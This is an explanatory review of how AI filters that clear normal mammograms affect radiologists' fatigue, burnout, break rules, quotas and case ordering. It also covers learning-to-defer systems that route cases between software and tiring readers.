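Some of the clearest descriptions of easy cases as breaks come from other branches of medicine. *First year experiences with a palliative out-patients structure for patients with COPD* reports interviews with staff at a clinic for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive lung condition. The clinic had eliminated unnecessary consultations. Doctors and nurses said the new system made better use of their skills, but that the work was demanding and at times mentally exhausting. They said routine consultations had previously given them a chance "to breathe". However, many of the remaining conversations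 were about death, so emotional strain could explain some of the exhaustion.

British general practitioners described a similar change in *Advanced Clinical Practitioners in Primary Care in the UK*. One recalled clinics with many patients who had coughs, sore throats or sticky eyes and took very little time. Nurse practitioners now see many of them, while the doctors still have ten minutes for each of the more complex patients who remain. The doctors mostly thought the new caseload suited their skills, but found the work more intense and stressful.

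That complaint is largely about the length of the appointment. The equivalent in screening would be to refill the list to 100 slow exams and still expect the reader to finish in 85 minutes. The interviews are evidence of strain, but we can't tell from them how much of it comes from losing easy patients and how much from not having more time for difficult ones.

Reading a quick mammogram also takes much less time than the breaks psychologists usually study. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* defines a short rest break as three to ten minutes. In a randomly ordered list with the German proportions, an average of 1.3 tagged exams would separate one slow exam from the next, which is about 51 seconds at 39 seconds per exam. Only about 6% of the gaps would contain the at least five tagged exams needed to fill three minutes, and the reader would be searching images and making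 decisions throughout.

Shorter pauses might still do some good. In the experiment reported in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, people repeatedly decided whether a reward was worth the effort, and part of their fatigue went away when they rested. But their breaks were rest, not an easier version of the task, and the experiment concerned their willingness to make an effort, not their ability to spot a faint abnormality.

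Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Mental Fatigue Modulates Dynamic Adaptation to Perceptual Demand in Speeded Detection*, volunteers responded to a signal faster if the previous signal had been faint. As they tired, this advantage grew when the new signal was also faint. One difficult item seems to have prepared them for the next, so an easy one in between would not have helped. But the task was only to react to a simple signal, and the effect may not carry over to exams that take a minute to read.

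The German timings do not support another assumption of the argument about strain, that every exam on a filtered list needs a long search. The median for exams that the software left unclassified was only 30 seconds, not much longer than the median for all screening exams in Norway, so about half of a filtered mammography list would still be fairly quick to read. If quick exams do provide pauses, filtering would make the pauses less common but would not remove them. That may not be true in other specialties. The review *Radiologist burnout* suggests that spending all day on scans of treated cancers or post-operative brain tumours could cause radiologists stress, but this is opinion.

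Removing easy cases makes doubtful exams more frequent. Based on the PRAIM counts, an exam that at least one radiologist found suspicious would come up about once in every five exams instead of once in every eight or nine. The number of these exams in the session would fall from 12 to 9 if the department did not refill the list, and rise to 16 or 20 if it did. No measurement described here shows whether doubt builds up from one exam to the next, so this part of the argument remains opinion.

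### What the burnout surveys measured

Burnout is a response to chronic stress at work, not the tiredness that follows one long session. Its main components are emotional exhaustion, a detached or cynical attitude, and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Burnout could still get worse if reading only difficult exams were stressful every day.

Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, 2024). Respondents counted as burned out if they scored high enough on emotional exhaustion or detachment. After statistical weighting to make the groups comparable, 40.9% of those who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images were burned out, compared with 38.6% of the others. The difference came mainly from emotional exhaustion.

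The AI users had heavier workloads to begin with. They typically worked 45 hours a week instead of 40 and interpreted 131 images a day instead of 100. They were also far more likely to work in top-tier hospitals. Weighting reduced the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3, and better workload data might have reduced it further.

Liu and colleagues report that the odds of burnout were 20% higher among AI users. The odds calculated from the weighted percentages differ by only about 10%, so the larger figure probably reflects further adjustments in the statistical model. The odds also rose with frequency of use, which could mean that AI caused burnout or that exhausted radiologists turned to AI more often. They acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

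Among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, regular users had 55% higher odds of burnout than non-users, compared with 10% higher odds among those with high acceptance. Liu and colleagues also emphasise the combination of AI and heavy workload, but the interaction between the two was not statistically significant.

A smaller Chinese survey seems to contradict these results. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, surveyed 522 radiologists and technicians in 2024 and found less burnout among those who had used AI for longer. The correlation was −0.112, so length of use accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in burnout. Deng and colleagues conclude that encouraging AI use helps prevent burnout, but a weak correlation cannot establish that. Staff who burned out may have left before they could become long-term users.

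The two surveys may also be compatible. Liu and colleagues asked how often radiologists used AI, while Deng and colleagues asked how long they had been using it. New software could add to the strain at first, then become easier to work with. *Radiologist burnout* compares the two surveys and finds the evidence inconclusive.

### Tools that add decisions

Neither survey singled out people who read filtered lists. With much of the AI in radiology, readers still read every exam and must also check the AI's output. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* reports a company's survey in which 57% of radiologists did not routinely use AI. Those who did used it mainly to help detect subtle findings or as a second opinion.

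Some radiologists find that such tools increase their mental load. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who is generally optimistic about AI, complains of having "to make more decisions every single day because of the AI". In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its detections are real.

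These are the views of experienced practitioners, and the mixed timing data make them plausible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. Almost 67% of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but meta-analyses of 12 comparable studies found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

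A filter that clears exams takes decisions away from readers, the opposite of what Moriarity describes. In 2019, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton made separate forecasts for filters and for software that marks suspicious areas. They expected the marking software to interrupt readers with false alarms and perhaps lower their specificity. A department can combine the two, as the Córdoba trial did, and any fatigue could then come from the harder list, the extra marks or both.

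Surveys of radiologists' expectations do not answer this question, because they don't measure how radiologists feel after reading a filtered list. *Radiologist burnout* reports that 50.8% of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology thought AI would reduce their reporting workload, while 49.2% thought it would increase it. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists and found that about 81% were positive or somewhat positive about AI in screening. But only six preferred to use it for triage, while 21 wanted it to replace one of the two readers. Those who had trouble finding time to read screening exams tended to be more favourable.

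### Fatigue during a difficult session

An experiment with breast-screening readers comes closer to a direct measurement. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 45 readers from six English centres as they read 40 tomosynthesis cases. Nineteen cases were cancers, and an expert panel had rated 21 of the 40 as difficult or very difficult. Sessions averaged 106 minutes. Twenty-one readers took a break (median 7.6 minutes), and the other 24 read without one.

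Tired people tend to blink for longer and reopen their eyes more slowly. Readers with and without breaks had similar blinks during the first ten cases, which took about 26 minutes. After that, those without breaks showed more signs of fatigue, while those with breaks showed no significant change over the session. The average difference was small, with blinks lasting 296 milliseconds in one group and 286 in the other.

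The readers' own fatigue ratings are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in one place as levels of fatigue and in another as differences. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gives a score of 44 for readers without breaks and 33 for readers with them. The group without breaks started with a lower average, 24 compared with 32. If the scores are increases, the two groups finished almost equally tired, at about 68 and 65.

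Overall accuracy was 87% both with and without breaks. Median sensitivity among readers without breaks fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second, but that is a difference of about one cancer and could be due to chance. Partridge and colleagues also did not assign breaks at random. Readers at three centres had breaks and readers at the other three did not, except for one who needed a break and was analysed with the group that had them.

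The experiment reasonably supports the idea that real breaks limit fatigue during difficult reading. It does not show whether easy exams have the same effect, because nobody read an ordinary list for comparison. As a rough guide, the short filtered list would take 48 minutes, not much longer than the 40-minute stretches these readers worked between breaks, while the fully refilled list would take 112 minutes, longer than the whole test lasted on average.

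Fatigue measurements from the Córdoba trial would be more relevant because its radiologists read a filtered list. The published accounts described earlier cover exams, cancers and recalls, but not how tired the readers became.

### An experiment that could separate the claims

A screening programme could test the pause argument without leaving any exam unread. Software would tag the normal exams, hide the tags from readers, and randomly assign each reader's sessions to one of two formats. In the mixed format, the reader would read all 100 exams in random order. In the sorted format, the same reader would read the 43 untagged exams in one session and the 57 tagged ones on another day.

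Researchers would compare only the untagged exams, so difficulty would be the same in both formats. They could measure blinks and ask for fatigue ratings at the 10th, 20th and 43rd untagged exam. If quick exams are restful, readers should be fresher at the 43rd untagged exam in a mixed session, despite having read for up to 37 minutes longer. If monotony or screen time matters more, they should be fresher in the sorted session.

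Two more formats would answer the remaining questions. In one, readers would get the 43 untagged exams, with blank pauses lasting as long as the removed quick exams would have taken, to test whether an easy exam relieves fatigue as much as a rest. In the other, the programme would add slow exams to the sorted list to bring it back to 85 minutes, to measure their effect at the same screen time. Readers in every format would need to set their own pace, because a quota would add time pressure to the comparison.

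A trial that measured only fatigue could be fairly small. About 30 readers who each tried both formats would be enough to detect an average difference of ten points on the 100-point scale, if the difference varied from reader to reader with a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial that measured missed cancers would have to be far larger. The English case-order trial needed more than a million women to look for one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

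Taylor-Phillips and Stinton recommend building such trials into the software that screening programmes already use, and taking several simple fatigue measurements from the same radiologists whose errors the programme records. Researchers could then test whether longer blinks or higher fatigue ratings predict missed cancers, which the experiment with breaks was too small to show.

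## How can sessions, quotas and routing be adapted to a harder caseload?

A department that installs a filter has to set session lengths and quotas before anyone has run such a trial. Other inspection jobs limit how long people may look at images without a break, but the researchers who analysed the English mammography data advise against such a limit for breast screening.

### Break rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* normally limits airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes of image review, followed by at least 10 minutes of rest or other work away from the images. The limit applies only while images arrive without interruption.

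NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Laboratory Organisation* (2003) sets micro-breaks of several seconds every 10 to 15 minutes for cervical screeners, and a main break of 20 minutes after no more than two hours at the microscope. Screeners may spend four hours a day on microscopy, or up to five if the laboratory continuously monitors their performance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention the 10-to-15-minute rule in their 2024 study of English readers, where it sounds stricter than it is.

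For mammography, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers go through several sessions of up to 200 women in a row if they wish, with few interruptions and with breaks whenever they choose.

| Work | Longest stretch | Main break | Share of time on breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening, European rule | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | A third |
| Cervical screening, NHS guide of 2003 | 2 hours | 20 minutes | A seventh |
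| Mammography, advice from the English data | Reader's choice | Reader's choice | Reader's choice |

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different kinds of evidence. The NHS guide cites studies in which cervical screeners reported more fatigue and discomfort the longer they worked, and less after regular breaks. The screeners also slowed down as they worked, whereas mammography readers speed up. The English mammography data do not include how readers felt, and breaks could easily make readers more comfortable without changing how many cancers they find.

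The airport limit is probably too strict even for airports. CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre, concludes from the four-month field study of baggage screeners that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screeners in that study also felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop.

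At the German reading speeds, a reader could get through about 18 exams on a filtered mammography list in 20 minutes. Frequent breaks could also raise recalls slightly, because English readers recalled the most women at the start of a session. The fitted rates suggest an average recall rate of at most 4.5% in sessions of 18 exams, compared with 4.0% in sessions of 100.

The evidence does not support unlimited sessions either, because most exams in the English sessions were easy. In the experiment with difficult tomosynthesis cases, readers who worked without breaks showed more signs of fatigue after about 26 minutes.

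The best choice for now is probably to let readers choose their own breaks, with the NHS limit of two hours (about 107 filtered exams) as a backstop for those who would otherwise work through a backlog without stopping. Readers could also take micro-breaks of 15 seconds every 10 to 15 minutes, which would take up only about 2% of the session. According to the guide, changing tasks can relieve tired eyes better than a formal rest, so readers could use the longer breaks for phone calls or meetings.

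Cervical screening in England has become a filtered caseload since 2003. Laboratories now test each sample for high-risk HPV first, and screeners normally examine only the positive ones. *Cervical screening laboratory HPV testing and cytology services* (2019) replaced the old guide. The current guide, *Cervical screening guidance for laboratories providing HPV testing and cytology services*, notes that many HPV-positive samples look normal and warns screeners not to change their criteria for abnormality. Mammography departments could give readers of a filtered list the same warning, but telling people the odds in the luggage experiments did little to change how many weapons they missed.

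### Quotas in minutes

A quota that counts every exam as one becomes more demanding as exams get harder, but a limit on hours does not. The record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2018), describes a cervical programme that limited screeners to five hours of primary screening a day and 12,000 smears a year. Over 220 working days, a screener who reached both limits would average 5.5 minutes per smear. If smears became harder and took seven minutes each, the limit on hours would hold the screener to about 9,400 a year without anyone revising the quota.

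Managers still need to predict how much work a team can finish, and weighted counts are better for that. Based on the PRAIM reading times, an exam tagged normal counts as 0.76 of an average exam and an untagged one as 1.31. A quota of 100 average exams is then equivalent to 76 untagged ones. In practices that pay by output, a reader who finished 43 untagged exams would be credited with 56 average exams.

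Weights need regular checks because they go out of date when the software or the cut-off changes. For example, the cytology rule still counts a long digital review as half a slide. A department that bases its weights on the times of hurried readers would also make that pace the standard. Weights are useful for planning and pay, but a limit on hours protects the reader better.

Filtering also makes minimum quotas harder to meet. Readers in the English programme must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. A filter with the German proportions would cut a reader's 5,000 exams to about 2,165, but those would include nearly all of the roughly 31 cancers that screening would find among the original 5,000.

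Reading 2,165 filtered exams might be enough if the minimum is meant only to keep readers familiar with cancer, but they might need some of the cleared exams back if it is also meant to keep them familiar with normal breasts. A programme that kept the minimum at 5,000 would have to divide the remaining work among fewer readers, and each would spend about 93 hours a year on those exams instead of 71.

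### The order and mix of cases

Changing the order of the list is easier than changing its length. One approach to reordering relies on visual adaptation, in which the visual system adjusts its sensitivity to what a person has been looking at. *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images* examines whether this happens with medical images. If it does, a reader who has just seen several breasts of similar density may more easily notice an unusual spot in the next one.

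In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read 150 exams in three orders: at random, from the least to the most dense breast, and grouped by software so that similar-looking exams came together. Half of the exams showed cancer.

| Order | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time per exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
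| Random | 0.92 | 81% | 86% | 27.9 seconds |
| Rising density | 0.93 | 81% | 89% | 24.3 seconds |
| Similar-looking | 0.92 | 80% | 84% | 28.4 seconds |

Ordering exams by density made reading 13% faster and slightly more accurate, with a statistically significant gain in AUC. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms, 104 instead of 138 in 975 readings of healthy exams, but Gommers and colleagues do not count this difference in specificity as evidence of an effect (P = 0.04), presumably because they ran several tests.

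Adaptation may not be the reason for the improvement. If it were, grouping exams by appearance should also have helped, but that didn't improve accuracy and made reading slightly slower. Ordering exams by rising density also puts the hardest ones last, when readers may have warmed up or become stricter. AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density* quotes the researchers as saying larger studies need to confirm the results.

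Sorting exams by breast density might help less on a filtered list, because dense breasts are harder for software to classify and the remaining exams may vary less in density than an ordinary batch. But sorting takes almost no effort, and the English case-order trial found no harm when both readers read a batch in the same order, so a department could try it with little risk.

Another option is to mix some of the cleared exams back in, though none of the studies described here tested whether this relieves fatigue. If software clears 57 of every 100 exams and the department returns a random fifth of those, the reader gets about 11 extra exams, or roughly one for every four difficult ones. Reading all 11 would take about seven minutes.

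Returned exams would also serve as a safety check. PRAIM's radiologists found 45 cancers among the tagged exams, so reading a random fifth would have uncovered about nine of them. Evidence from cervical screening suggests that a quick look at everything may work better than a careful look at a sample. The NHS guide recommends a 60-second review of every slide first reported as negative or inadequate, and cites evidence that this is more effective and more cost-effective than fully rescreening a random 10%. For mammograms, looking at every cleared exam for 16 seconds would take 15 of the 37 minutes that the filter saves per 100 exams. If the aim is only to give readers a rest, a real break is the safer choice because at least some evidence supports it.

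### When should software pass on a case?

Most filters use a fixed cut-off, so they pass on the same exam whether the reader has just sat down or has been reading for three hours. A system that allows for fatigue would compare the reader's current accuracy with its own. Let h(x, n) be the probability that the reader gets case x right after reading n cases, s(x) the probability that the software gets it right, and c the price of the reader's attention. The software should defer the case to the reader only if

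h(x, n) − s(x) > c.

The threshold c is the gain in accuracy that a reading must exceed, on average, to be worth doing. If c is 3 percentage points, the department will do 100 readings only if they prevent more than three errors.

In an invented example, the reader loses one percentage point of accuracy for every 20 cases read. Some cases are doubtful, and others are very difficult for both the reader and the software.

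| Case | Software | Reader at the start | Reader after 80 cases | Best choice at the start | Best choice after 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 88% | 94% | 90% | Reader | Software |
| Very difficult | 70% | 80% | 76% | Reader | Reader |

The reader's advantage over the software on doubtful cases starts at 6 points and shrinks to 3 after 60 cases. From then on, the software should decide the doubtful cases. It should still send the reader the very difficult ones, where the reader remains 6 points better after 80 cases. The tired reader therefore gets fewer cases, but a higher share of them are very difficult.

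The example leaves out that each case makes the reader slightly less accurate on every later one. If a fresh reader has 80 more cases to read, one extra case lowers accuracy on each of them by 0.05 points, or 4 points in total. With the 3 points the example already counts against reading a case, the total loss is 7 points, more than the 6 gained. The software should then decide the doubtful case from the start, to save the reader for cases where the reader's advantage over the software is larger.

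Accuracy is also a poor measure for screening. If 7 in 1,000 women had cancer, the Norwegian first reader described earlier would classify 97.4% of women correctly, while a program that called every exam normal would be correct for 99.3%. A rule based on accuracy alone would therefore never use the reader. The reader does better than that program only if a missed cancer counts as much as at least five false alarms, so a real system would have to put a value on each kind of error.

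### A system that plans the whole session

Two papers from 2026 build systems that allow for changes in human accuracy. In Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, the system knows how many cases the person has already read. The simulated person improves briefly while warming up, reaches a peak and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

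w(n) = b + (p − b) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)]),

where n is the number of cases read, p the peak accuracy, b the lowest level, m the midpoint of the decline and k its steepness. Cases that the software handles cause no fatigue. Everything the person reads is equally tiring, however difficult it is, and there is no recovery until the next session.

The system learns by trial and error to get as many correct answers as possible over a session of 100 or 200 cases, so it can learn to save human readings for later cases. The investigators also set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that people read. During training, a penalty on human readings grows whenever the share is above the upper limit, which has much the same effect as raising c.

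Zhang and colleagues tested the system on everyday photographs, photographs sorted by emotion, microscope images from the MiceBone dataset, and samples of colon tissue. They compared it with four methods that assume a person's accuracy never changes. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy over every division of the work, from all human to all software. Their system beat the best fixed-accuracy method by 3.0 points on the everyday photographs and by 0.9 on the colon samples. The gains on the other two datasets fell in between.

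The size of the gain depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. The table shows the lead over the best alternative on the everyday photographs.

| Simulated person | Trained on this pattern | Pattern not singled out in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Normal fatigue | 3.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Rapid fatigue | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |

Zhang and colleagues simulated all of the fatigue, even in a section on "real-world human studies". There they took a curve from a 1997 study of mammography films, in which radiologists' detection of cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to a simulated person classifying colon samples. The decline was measured in real radiologists, but no radiologist worked with the system. The simulation also treats a fall in sensitivity as a fall in overall accuracy, although specificity may have risen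 at the same time.

### A system that follows the reader's recent answers

The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns from training data how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming any particular shape of decline. It can also take into account whether the person got the last deferred case right. It defers whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own, with no penalty for using the person's attention.

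In the simulations, the reader's accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, not on how many cases the reader has already read. The reader therefore tires just as much when the software reads a case, so giving early cases to the software does not keep the reader fresher for later ones.

Mou and colleagues also find that allowing for fatigue can help only if the person is better than the software at some times and worse at others. If a radiologist's accuracy starts at 95% and drops to 90%, and the software is right 85% of the time, the radiologist is always the best choice, so knowing about the decline doesn't change the decision. A positive price changes the point at which the best choice switches from one to the other, but there must still be a switch for allowing for fatigue to help.

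They tested the system on three tasks. For everyday photographs, they simulated answers using the accuracy curves of three online workers who had each labelled 200 images. Accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than with a system that ignores time. Replaying the workers' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could be due to chance. In simulations of hate speech detection, the gains were about one point.

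Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. Removing all information on whether the person's answers were right lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the photograph task. This is encouraging for screening, where readers' mistakes may take years to discover, but it also means that a simple timetable might provide much of the gain.

The three workers were far from typical. Mou and colleagues searched the records of 2,571 people, found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session, and chose the three from those 18. One of the three had failed the usual attention check and may simply have stopped trying.

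The third task used chest X-rays, and the simulated radiologist's decline was based on a study of residents' reports. In that study, the match between preliminary and final reports generally declined over the working day and partly recovered around midday. Mou and colleagues rescaled this pattern to accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%. These limits come from radiologists' results on different diseases, so the 19-point range does not measure fatigue.

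Even so, the decline was "too small to change the deferral decision over the week". Mou and colleagues therefore multiplied the changes within each day by three or six, and those between days by two. With the magnified curve, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general residents and from 0.77 to 0.81 for those in the emergency department. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. The unmagnified result is more informative for a radiology department because it suggests that even a fairly large decline would hardly change routing.

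### Checking the curves against real readers

The declines are much steeper in these simulations than in screening. The first row of the table uses the middle of each range that Zhang and colleagues set for colon samples.

| Source | Cases read | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated reader | 100 | Accuracy from a peak of 95% to 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues, curve from 1997 | 100 | Sensitivity from 78% to 66% |
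| Backmann and colleagues, Norwegian screening | 200 | Sensitivity from 88.6% to 84.8%, specificity from 94.8% to 96.2% |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, English screening | 200 | No significant change in sensitivity, recall rate from 4.7% to 3.2% |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, enriched test sets | 27 to 100 | Sensitivity from 41 points lower to 15 points higher |

Only the chest CT experiment showed a decline as steep as the simulated one, but a filtered caseload might produce steeper declines than ordinary screening does.

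The simulated decline may also have the wrong form. Both papers treat fatigue as a loss of accuracy, whereas screening readers mostly become stricter about which exams they flag. At the 200th exam in Norway, readers raised about 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 exams than at the tenth and flagged about 0.4 fewer cancers. Their accuracy had therefore improved, and a system that maximised accuracy would send them more exams late in the session. It should send them fewer only if a missed cancer counts for more than roughly 40 false alarms. In the English data the break-even point is about 20, although the fall in cancers there could be due to chance. The change can also go the other way. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning.

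Even if English readers' sensitivity falls from 73% to 66% by the 200th case, which exams they should see would barely change. The benefit of reading an exam is roughly the chance that it shows cancer multiplied by the reader's sensitivity. If a department has fresh readers see any exam with a cancer risk of at least 1 in 1,000, the cut-off for tired readers would be about 1.1 in 1,000. Fewer false alarms late in the session would lower that cut-off again.

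Screening exams can usually wait until the next day, which is better than giving a tired reader's cases to software. In the invented example, the tired reader has a 90% chance of getting a doubtful case right, compared with 88% for the software and 94% for the same reader after a night's sleep. For teams, Mou and colleagues similarly suggest sending each case to whichever reader is currently most reliable. Fatigue-aware deferral would be more useful in an emergency department at night, where a scan cannot wait and there may be only one radiologist. But if the software takes over more cases whenever the radiologist tires, there may be nobody checking its mistakes when the department has the fewest staff.
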